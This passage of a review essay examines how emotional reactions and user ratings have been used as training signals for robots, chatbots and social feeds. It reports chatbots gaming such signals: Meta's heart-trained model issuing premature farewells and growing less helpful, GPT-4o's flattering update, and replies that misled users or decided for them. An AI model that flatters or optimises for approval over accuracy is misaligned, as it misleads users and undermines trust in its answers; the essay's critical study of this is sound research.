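The researchers think that a decision combines an early emotional response, which many people share, with considerations that vary from person to person. A participant might be excited by a film project but decline to fund it because they dislike the director. In a small group, such personal reasons add a lot of noise to the average choice. In *Neuroforecasting Reveals Generalizable Components of Choice* (2025), Genevsky, Tong and Knutson tested this by comparing groups that resembled the wider market with groups that didn't. Participants' choices forecast the market well only when the group was representative, but activity in the nucleus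 accumbens still helped forecast it when the group wasn't.

Other laboratories have reported similar results. Berns and Moore (2012), in *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity*, found that activity in the same region while 27 adolescents listened to unfamiliar songs correlated modestly with the songs' later sales, while the adolescents' ratings of how much they liked the songs did not. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) compared several ways of predicting the success of television advertisements. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, improved most on predictions from ordinary questionnaires. These replications of the general idea are encouraging, but each study covers a limited number of songs, videos or advertisements, and researchers can choose among many brain regions and moments when they look for a signal.

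The nucleus accumbens is one of the regions where Berridge's rats lost dopamine and stopped seeking food, so its signal may be closer to wanting than to liking. That would make it well suited to forecasting what people click on or pay for. None of these studies measured whether people were later glad they had watched the video or funded the project. The forecasts also predict which items will be popular, so they reveal little about what any one person values.

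### When feelings are most informative

A feeling is better evidence of how much someone values a thing when that thing caused it. Schwarz and Clore's students discounted their mood once they had another explanation for it, and an observer should likewise discount a feeling that something else explains. A cigarette packet does cause a smoker's craving, however, so identifying the cause isn't enough there. The observer also needs to distinguish wanting something from the reaction to having it.

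Experience matters too. The students had tasted the jams before rating them, and the newlyweds had known each other long enough to have more than a first impression. Someone imagining life with a colostomy has no such experience, which is one reason people forecast their feelings badly. But experience can't help much if the consequences take too long to appear. A smoker has had thousands of cigarettes and learned how each one feels, but any lung disease will come decades later. People can tell whether they like a jam at the first mouthful. A marriage lasts much longer, but a spouse's kindness or contempt has effects every day, so an automatic reaction can reflect them.

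The evidence for this last condition is indirect, because it comes from comparing studies of very different things. A better test would keep the activity the same and vary how soon its results appeared. Until someone runs that test, it is still reasonable to treat a parent's momentary reactions as better evidence of whether bath time is pleasant than of whether the evenings at home are worth having, because the bath is over in twenty minutes while the parent may not know for years what the evenings meant to the child.

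## Training machines on emotional signals

Suppose a household robot runs the child's bath and tries to learn from the parent's reactions how to do it better. Its camera records a scowl. To learn from the scowl, the robot has to infer an emotion from the image, infer from that emotion an evaluation of something it did, and convert that evaluation into a reward, the number it is trained to increase.

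Each of these steps can go wrong. The parent may be scowling in concentration rather than annoyance. They may be annoyed about a message from work. Or they may be annoyed that the robot splashed the floor, but react so late that the robot is penalised for fetching the towel. Any of these mistakes will distort the reward, and the robot will repeat whatever scored well.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar sequence for human feedback in general. A system measures something a person does and translates the measurement into a form that can update a reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of a given behaviour. The system then trains an agent to score well on that model. A person who taps a heart under a chatbot's reply means to give feedback, but a person who scowls usually doesn't, so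 the system has to infer more when it translates a scowl.

### From a face to an emotion

People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time an angry person does something else with their face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether, as many people assume, a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. The review included a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 19 per cent of emotional episodes, and the intensity of that face had a correlation of 0.32 with measures of the emotion.

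A scowl could still be strong evidence of anger if people rarely scowled for other reasons. Most studies don't report how often people scowl when they aren't angry, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. If people scowled in 19 per cent of angry episodes and 2 per cent of others (the second figure is invented), the ratio would be 9.5. If they scowled in 15 per cent of the others, it would be about 1.3, and the robot would learn very little from a scowl.

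Research on smiles suggests that reasons other than happiness can strongly affect whether people smile. Psychologists have long thought that a smile that also raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes is a spontaneous sign of happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. These smiles depended more on whether the fighters were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

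Even if software detected every scowl, it would still have to infer what each one meant, so better cameras won't solve this problem. When Barrett and colleagues wrote, software could already identify facial movements with over 90 per cent accuracy in ideal laboratory pictures, although its accuracy fell below 83 per cent in everyday ones. Sensors on the body aren't an easy alternative, because blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry.

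Barrett's theory of constructed emotion predicts this kind of variation, but other researchers have found more consistency in facial expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial reaction to a video very accurately predicted the average feeling people reported. Individuals still varied widely, partly because they felt different things. The two sets of findings are compatible because averaging over many viewers removes much of the individual variation. A film studio could use the average to judge whether a scene is sad, but the robot has no such average because it learns from one parent and each splash happens only once.

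Research has traditionally used posed expressions, which can also make emotions look easier to recognise than they are (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025, *Faking It Isn't Making It*). People pose the expected face more consistently than they make it during a real emotion, so software trained on poses may mainly learn how people think emotions look. Even professional actors vary in how they pose emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found moderately reliable and specific expressions for only 3 of 13 emotions in photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios.

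### From words to an emotion

Machines can estimate some feelings better when people describe what has happened to them. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 adults an AI companion for two weeks. In each of 1,093 sessions, a participant described an event by voice or text and rated how pleasant, in control and aroused they felt on scales from 1 to 9. The companion estimated the same ratings from the words, and participants gave theirs before seeing its estimates.

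| Feeling | Correlation between estimate and self-report | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Control | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.7 |

The estimates account for about 45 per cent of the variation in pleasantness but only 6 per cent in arousal. The companion had advantages over a camera, because participants had told it about their lives and given it an example of how they rated an event, but it worked only from transcripts and so missed their tone of voice. Eight participants said that it had recognised roughly what they felt but misjudged how strongly they felt it. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one explained. Some adapted to these errors. One softened her wording so that the companion wouldn't exaggerate her feelings, which made her words a slightly different signal.

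The companion also estimated how participants felt after it had talked them through the event. These later estimates of arousal were 1.1 points too low on average, compared with 0.1 points too low beforehand, so the companion overestimated how much people had calmed down by their own account. If a system used such estimates to reward itself for calming people, the reward would be too large.

Participants usually felt understood, with an average rating of 5.45 out of 7, but this rating had almost no relation to the accuracy of the companion's estimates, which they never saw. They felt understood when the companion asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Rewarding a companion for making people feel understood would therefore do little to make its estimates more accurate.

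Even a system that estimated pleasantness perfectly would still have to infer from a person's emotion how they evaluate the experience. One participant valued the companion's recognition that saying goodbye can be sad even when the experience as a whole is good. A system that treated sadness as disapproval would have wrongly concluded that the participant disapproved of the visit.

### Watching people watch a taxi

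A machine can learn directly which facial movements go with good and bad outcomes, without first identifying the emotion. Cui, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), partly because a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for collecting a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told them that their pay depended on the taxi's score and that their reactions were being recorded, but not that a machine would learn from those reactions.

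Because the researchers knew the score at every moment, they could label each stretch of video with the correct reward. They trained a neural network to predict the reward from face and head movements over a window long enough to include late reactions. This didn't require classifying anyone as angry or happy.

People found this difficult. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the passenger, roadblock and parked car by value, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on recordings it hadn't trained on. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimates of the three objects' values, and in nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi following a random policy. The network could also help rank a robot arm's attempts to sort rubbish for recycling when the researchers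 averaged several viewers' reactions.

This was an early demonstration that faces contain usable information about how a task is going. But the experiment avoided most of the difficulties a robot would face in a home. The viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing to watch except the taxi, so the researchers could reasonably assume the viewers were reacting to it. The viewers also had a financial reason to want what the score measured. The network learned how people look when a known goal goes well or badly, but a household robot would have to find out what the goal is.

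### Turning a brain signal into a reward

Recent studies have replaced the camera with scalp electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential. The response is automatic, so people don't have to press a button or think about giving feedback.

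Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a simulated robot arm. They started with existing recordings from twelve people who had watched a robot that sometimes did something unexpected. They cut the recordings into two-second segments, each labelled as following an error or not, and trained a decoder to tell the two kinds apart. Each person's decoder learned from the other eleven people, and most were between 70 and 90 per cent accurate. Given a new segment, the decoder produces a probability p that the person saw an error, and the reward is

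r = 1 − p

The arm receives a reward of 0.2 if the decoder is 80 per cent confident that the person saw a mistake, and 0.9 if it is only 10 per cent confident. The researchers added this to an ordinary reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions.

The arm had to pick up a can and put it in the right place without hitting the objects around it. By the last third of training, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with the brain signals and never without them. It reached a higher rate, 54 per cent, with a detailed reward that the researchers designed by hand.

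Some of the same researchers used the twelve recordings again in Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. This time they varied how much the signal counted:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

With this formula, the decoder has no influence when it is completely unsure (p = 0.5), and a likely error lowers the reward. The arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time without brain signals and 37 per cent with α at 0.3. When α rose to 0.5, success fell to 14 per cent. The arm also collided less on average at that setting, so the researchers suspect that noisy error signals had made it too cautious. All these figures varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points around the 37 per cent. The earlier study had its best results at a weight of 0.7, the highest tested, so the right weight evidently depends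 on the set-up.

In both studies, the researchers trained a simulated arm by replaying signals from people who had watched a different robot, so the signals couldn't be reactions to the arm's latest move. Neither paper explains how the researchers matched the signals to what the arm was doing. If they chose error signals whenever the arm made a mistake, then they decided what counted as a mistake, not the people in the recordings. The studies are useful evidence that an arm can learn from a signal as noisy as a decoded brain response, but they don't test whether a robot can learn from someone who is watching it.

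A live version would still detect only what the person perceives as mistakes, which depends on what they think the robot is supposed to do. Suppose a supermarket asks an employee to watch a robot throw away unsold food, and the employee thinks the waste is shameful. Their brain may well produce an error signal when the robot misses the bin, and none when it drops a good loaf into the bin. A robot trained on that signal would learn the task and get better at throwing away food, but it would learn nothing about what the employee values.

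The same signal could be useful once someone has set the goal by a better method. If the parent has asked the robot to keep the stairs clear, the parent's error signal when it puts a toy lorry there is a quick and effortless correction. But the robot can't learn from that signal whether clear stairs matter more than letting the child finish a game there.

### A simulated user's feelings

Chatbots need far more practice conversations than volunteers could provide, which is one reason to replace the person with another model. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 plays a user who wants emotional support. It receives a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot, it reasons about how this person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message.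 The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios. Its average score on a benchmark of similar conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they compared it with in mid-2025. The share of conversations that ended with the user below 10 points fell from 76 to 9 per cent. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and a version trained the same way without this step reached 61.7. The model also largely kept its mathematics and coding ability.

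Training made the model much better at raising the score, but whether it became better at comforting people depends on what the score measures. Wang and colleagues call their rewards verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the user's personality and situation. A researcher can therefore retrace how DeepSeek-V3 arrived at 85, but can't check that number against a real person's feelings. The simulated user's emotion is a model's guess, unlike the answer to a sum, which is right or wrong regardless of the model that checks it.

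DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and evaluation, so the benchmark can't distinguish whether the chatbot learned how to comfort people or what DeepSeek-V3 rates as comforting. In casual conversations, which the chatbot hadn't trained on, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, and all five leading models in the comparison scored higher. Earlier work found that scores from this kind of simulated user correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. This is a reason to take the scores seriously, but it is far from enough to establish how a particular person would react to a particular reply.

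One advantage of simulated users over living ones is that they can react to several alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used this to train assistants that help people complete tasks. At each point, the assistant generates several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion scored as +1, 0 or −1. The reward for a reply is its score minus the average score of those replies, divided by their standard deviation. If the user would be annoyed whatever the assistant said, every reply scores the same and none of them affects the training.

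This removes much of the incidental affect that makes the parent's scowl hard to interpret, because any irritation the user already felt affects all the replies equally. A researcher can't do this with a real person, whose mood changes after hearing the first reply. Feng and colleagues also give a separate reward for completing the task, so an assistant can't succeed just by being pleasant. In their experiments, emotional rewards improved both task success and users' sentiment ratings overall.

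### Who should judge what a user needs?

Using a model's guess might be justified if human judges were worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo-N1* that they often are, because people can't reliably say what kind of empathy someone else needs. A reply that seems natural to an expressive person may feel intrusive to a reserved one. Nobody can fully take another person's point of view, so human annotators' ratings drift towards what they would have liked themselves.

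Zhang and colleagues therefore use the model Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer the user's personality, preferences and sensitivities from the conversation. Gemini then writes five replies that range from poor to excellent for that user and explains each grade. The person who originally annotated the conversation checks the results. The researchers use these replies to train a reward model, and their chatbot earns a reward for empathy only when its reply beats one that Gemini graded as middling.

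The argument is a good reason not to ask strangers, but it doesn't rule out asking the user. Someone who has just had a bad day can often say whether they want advice or only want to be heard, even if they can't explain why. Several of the people who tried the companion for two weeks did this. The argument also doesn't show that a model can take another person's point of view when an annotator can't. Gemini may be biased toward a particular way of expressing empathy, and that bias would be harder to notice than an annotator's because it would affect every user in the same direction. Gemini was also inconsistent about what makes a reply better. When Zhang and colleagues had it improve replies it had already graded as good or excellent, it often made them worse, so they stopped having it revise those replies.

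Another reason for caution comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), in which Marks and Vollberg asked ten language models to rate, from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Most of the models rated the feeling of a gain as stronger than that of an equal loss, whereas the people in Charpentier and colleagues' gambling study felt the two about equally strongly. On average, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at 76 per cent of maximum happiness and losses of the same size at 19 per cent of maximum unhappiness. A base model, which had learned only to predict text, showed the same pattern. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have picked it up from human writing, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

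The ratings also depended on how the researchers asked. When a model rated each sum in a separate prompt, even small sums often received ratings of strong feeling, and larger sums raised the ratings little. When two of the models rated all the sums together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money, and the tilt towards gains disappeared or reversed. Marks and Vollberg conclude that where models depart from the human pattern, their ratings are "unreliable proxies for human affective forecasts".

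The models in this study, however, rated their own feelings about money, while a simulated user must judge how a described person would feel about a reply. A model might do badly at one and well at the other. The companion's estimates of pleasantness matched people's own reports fairly well, which suggests that models can do better when they have a real person's account to work from. A more direct test would be to have real people hold the same kinds of conversation with the trained chatbot and rate their feelings after each reply, then compare their ratings with the simulated user's. Even if the ratings agreed closely, the reward would still measure how people felt when the conversation ended, not whether they were glad of it the next day.

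## What happens when AI products are judged by immediate reactions

Companies with millions of users have less need for simulated users, because real people react to their products all day. Social media companies used these reactions to decide what to show people well before chatbots became popular, and chatbot developers have since used their own users' reactions to train models.

These companies can record behaviour, such as clicking on a post, lingering over it, replying to it or coming back the next day. They can also record ratings, such as a thumbs-up, which express a verdict. They usually have no record of what people felt at the time. Emoji reactions fit more than one of these categories, since someone who taps an angry face has clicked and has named a feeling, but may not have felt it.

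### Anger on Facebook

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Drawing on the company's internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 its ranking formula counted each emoji as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", so the post must have made a stronger emotional impression.

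In a simplified, invented case, each like adds one point to a post's score and each angry face adds five. A post about a village fair gets 100 likes and scores 100. A post accusing the council of a cover-up gets 10 likes and 30 angry faces, so it scores 160 and appears higher in people's feeds.

The formula rewarded strong reactions whether or not they were pleasant. This has some merit because people get angry about things they care about, and one Facebook employee pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements. But an angry face could also be an objection to the post itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once publicly encouraged a user to click it to show dislike, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often. The formula counted an angry face as five likes whether the person was glad to have seen a report of an injustice or wished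 the post would go away.

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Anger was rare, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 11 billion for love and 63 billion likes, so it can't have affected the average post much, but it could greatly boost particular posts. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2017 report that hyper-political publishers were especially good at making their readers angry.

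Facebook cut the value of every emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut anger to zero and raised love and sad to two. Its researchers had found that "wow" and "haha", like anger, were more common on toxic posts and misinformation, while "sad" seemed safer. Whether an emotion was pleasant was therefore a poor guide to whether it was a useful signal.

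After the change, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other parts of the formula at about the same time, so the change in anger's weight may not explain the whole improvement. But since activity didn't fall, the extra weight on anger had probably done little even for engagement, which was its purpose.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

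Facebook's documents don't show whether people wanted to see the posts that angered them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question with 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. The site ranked tweets by predicting whether a person would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in a random order and reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

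The table shows how tweets chosen for engagement differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants more tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Over all tweets, readers also felt slightly happier (0.12), sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that a company keeps whichever ranking brings people back, and that people come back when they feel good. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. People can evidently spend more time on a site while feeling angrier and, in the case of political tweets, while seeing more of what they would rather not see. For tweets in general, though, ranking by engagement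 matched what people wanted slightly better than ranking by recency.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets. This feed made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the one chosen for engagement. It also contained less hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common. People may sincerely prefer to hear only their own side, so asking them what they want does not guarantee an answer they would defend in public. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

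Participants said whether they wanted more tweets like the one they had just read, as one of several quick questions about each of some twenty tweets. Their answers were momentary ratings, so the study did not compare passing reactions with reflection. The answers still differed from what the engagement ranking selected. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the engagement ranking had already selected about half of the tweets available for the simulated feed.

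### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Developers usually train chatbots partly on the judgements of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried using feedback from the users themselves. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1 per cent of replies.

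The researchers collected a million examples, choosing them so that a tenth had received hearts. They used these to train a reward model that takes up to ten turns of a conversation and estimates the probability that the latest reply will get a heart. The model was very good at predicting hearts in aggregate. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

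They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as scored by models trained on annotators' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
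| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28 per cent rise amounts to about 28 more in every 100,000 replies. Even after the rise, 99.87 per cent of replies got no heart, and the researchers can't tell whether users disliked them, thought them adequate or never considered leaving a reaction.

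Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a model that learned which of two replies annotators preferred, and such comparisons establish differences between replies but not a true zero. Still, it is clear that the more weight the hearts had, the less helpful the chatbot became by the annotators' standard.

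The chatbot also learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. People often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Training on predicted hearts therefore encouraged farewells. When one user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version produced one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

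The hearts may have been good evidence, since someone who ends a conversation with a heart has probably enjoyed it. The error was crediting the last message for the heart. The household robot might make the same error if it attributed a scowl to the towel it was fetching rather than the splash it had just made.

Apart from the farewells, the main change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Han and colleagues conclude that it mostly captures a positive tone and should be used only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the reply is also very helpful, which should allow farewells at the end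 of a conversation but not earlier.

### Why coming back is not endorsement

Part of the case for using hearts is that people who give them tend to return. Han and colleagues compared new users' behaviour on their first day with whether they were active between 8 and 14 days later. For every extra ten percentage points in the share of replies that got a heart, the odds of returning were 8 per cent higher. For the same increase, the odds were 5 per cent higher for a thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower for a thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people wrote and how many images they requested.

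If 40 per cent of new users would otherwise return (an invented figure), 8 per cent higher odds would raise this to about 42 per cent. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference when only one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The link may not be causal, because people who are enthusiastic about a new gadget will probably both give hearts and come back.

Even if hearts perfectly predicted whether users return, it would still be unclear what returning showed about their values. People return to a chatbot because it helped them, but also out of habit, boredom or loneliness, and smokers return to cigarettes they wish they had never started smoking. Someone who got a complete answer about a tax form, meanwhile, may have no reason to open the app again until next year. Returning also doesn't establish reflective endorsement, which is approval that survives having the facts and time to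 think, because people can return without having had either.

People may also come back simply because they have tried the product. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. This effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily, and their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans when the conversations were about personal matters.

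These new preferences aren't necessarily mistaken. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, which is a sensible reason to choose it again. But people who talked to a human also found their partner less judgemental than expected, and they became more likely to choose a human. People's later preferences therefore depended partly on which partner the researchers had randomly assigned them. A company that counted returning users couldn't see this, because it wouldn't know what those users would have wanted if they had spent the same five minutes with a human.

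Shi and colleagues also found that people who had asked for an AI and got one rated its empathy more highly than people who had asked for a human and got the AI instead. But when a language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups, so people's ratings seem to have partly reflected whether they got what they had asked for.

### Thumbs-up from people who don't know better

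On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

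According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in trials. The testers' unease was also an immediate reaction, and a vague one, but it was a better guide than the users' ratings, perhaps because the testers knew how the model normally behaved. Their instructions were to concentrate on tone and style and didn't mention flattery, so nobody had asked them to work out what was bothering them. If OpenAI had followed Brady's advice to treat an emotion as a question to investigate, it would have asked them to do so.

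OpenAI's explanation is an after-the-fact diagnosis, not an experiment, so it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of another chatbot, gives a better idea of what people approve of. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used software to classify conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not really their own, or act against their values. Examples include confirming a user's story of persecution, calling a partner "toxic", and writing a whole series of romantic messages for a user to send. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

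The researchers then turned to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Where the potential for any of these distortions was moderate or severe, the share of thumbs-up was above average. In a small number of cases, the transcript also contained signs that the harm had occurred, and here the ratings diverged:

| What the transcript suggests | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The user could be misled about facts, values or actions | Above average |
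| The user has adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user has made a value judgement that isn't their own | Well below average |
| The user has acted against their own values | Well below average |

Some of the users who had acted sent messages that the chatbot wrote, regretted it at once, and told the chatbot, "It wasn't me." Their low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the software used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify these cases. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Most of these users went on believing what the chatbot had confirmed, so they couldn't mark its replies down for errors they hadn't noticed.

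Suppose a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, and thanks the chatbot for taking him seriously. His gratitude is sincere, and it shows that he cares about his safety and wants to know the truth, but it isn't evidence that he values being misled. Like the parent who blamed the wrong person for the lorry on the stairs, he has a real concern but a mistaken belief. Asking him to rate the conversation again a month later would make no difference if he still held the belief.

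Sharma and colleagues could not compare these ratings with the ratings the same people would have given a more careful reply. Users may have liked the warmth of the conversations, or that the chatbot did what they asked, rather than anything that might mislead them. Ratings were also optional, and most people don't leave one. The researchers acknowledge that relying on someone else's judgement is often reasonable.

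They also tested whether the problem carries over into training. Developers often train chatbots using a preference model, a reward model that learns from comparisons between replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite replies that would mislead the user or make a decision for them. They generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed how likely the chosen ones were to encourage such dependence. Users seemed to prefer these replies, and although the preference model did not, it gave little protection against them.

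### Three weeks of flattery

A thumbs-up does not reveal how a user felt, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked people about their feelings directly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five experiments with 3,075 participants. The researchers gave the same model different instructions to create a flattering version, which affirmed the user's views and reasoning, and a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the experiments added a challenging version that argued back.

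In the longest experiment, 1,364 American adults were assigned to one of these versions or to a group that had no AI conversations. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about situations in which they might do something unwise, such as end a friendship or neglect their sleep. People with the flattering version felt better after their sessions, felt more understood, and found the conversations more helpful than people with the other two versions did.

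By the end, however, their general mood was no better than that of people who used the other versions. They were also less satisfied with their offline social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A difference of that size means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattered group about 56 per cent of the time. The flattered group spent just as much time with other people.

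Ibrahim and colleagues think that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Flattered participants felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the loss of satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering version made participants expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. But the researchers had planned social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and this kind of statistical analysis can't prove the mechanism. Lower satisfaction might also be partly justified if some people realised that their friends were poor listeners.

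Whatever the explanation, the session ratings could not have revealed the change, because each rating covered only one conversation and the change was in the rest of the person's life. This would be true even if people reported their feelings with perfect accuracy. A company that averaged the twelve reports would conclude that the flattering version was the best of the three.

In the final experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the other participants to say that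 it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often cited its objectivity.

People care about being understood, and in another of the experiments they said that emotional support from someone close mattered a good deal to them. Their choice is reasonable evidence that they value being understood, and it should not be quickly dismissed as weakness. It is much weaker evidence that they want flattery from an adviser, because the researchers asked whom they wanted to keep talking to after three exchanges, not whose advice they would be glad to have followed.

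### Asking again two days later

One remedy is to ask people to rate a chatbot's response again after they have had a chance to use it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this. BITE asks for a rating when someone finishes a conversation on a subject such as travel, shopping or homework. If an email later arrives on the same subject and shares much of the same wording, BITE shows the person the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

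Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Ratings of relevance, accuracy and clarity also fell more often than they rose.

Some people had checked the answer in the meantime. One participant, relying on the chatbot, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. Both people had new information, and time mattered only because it gave them a chance to get it.

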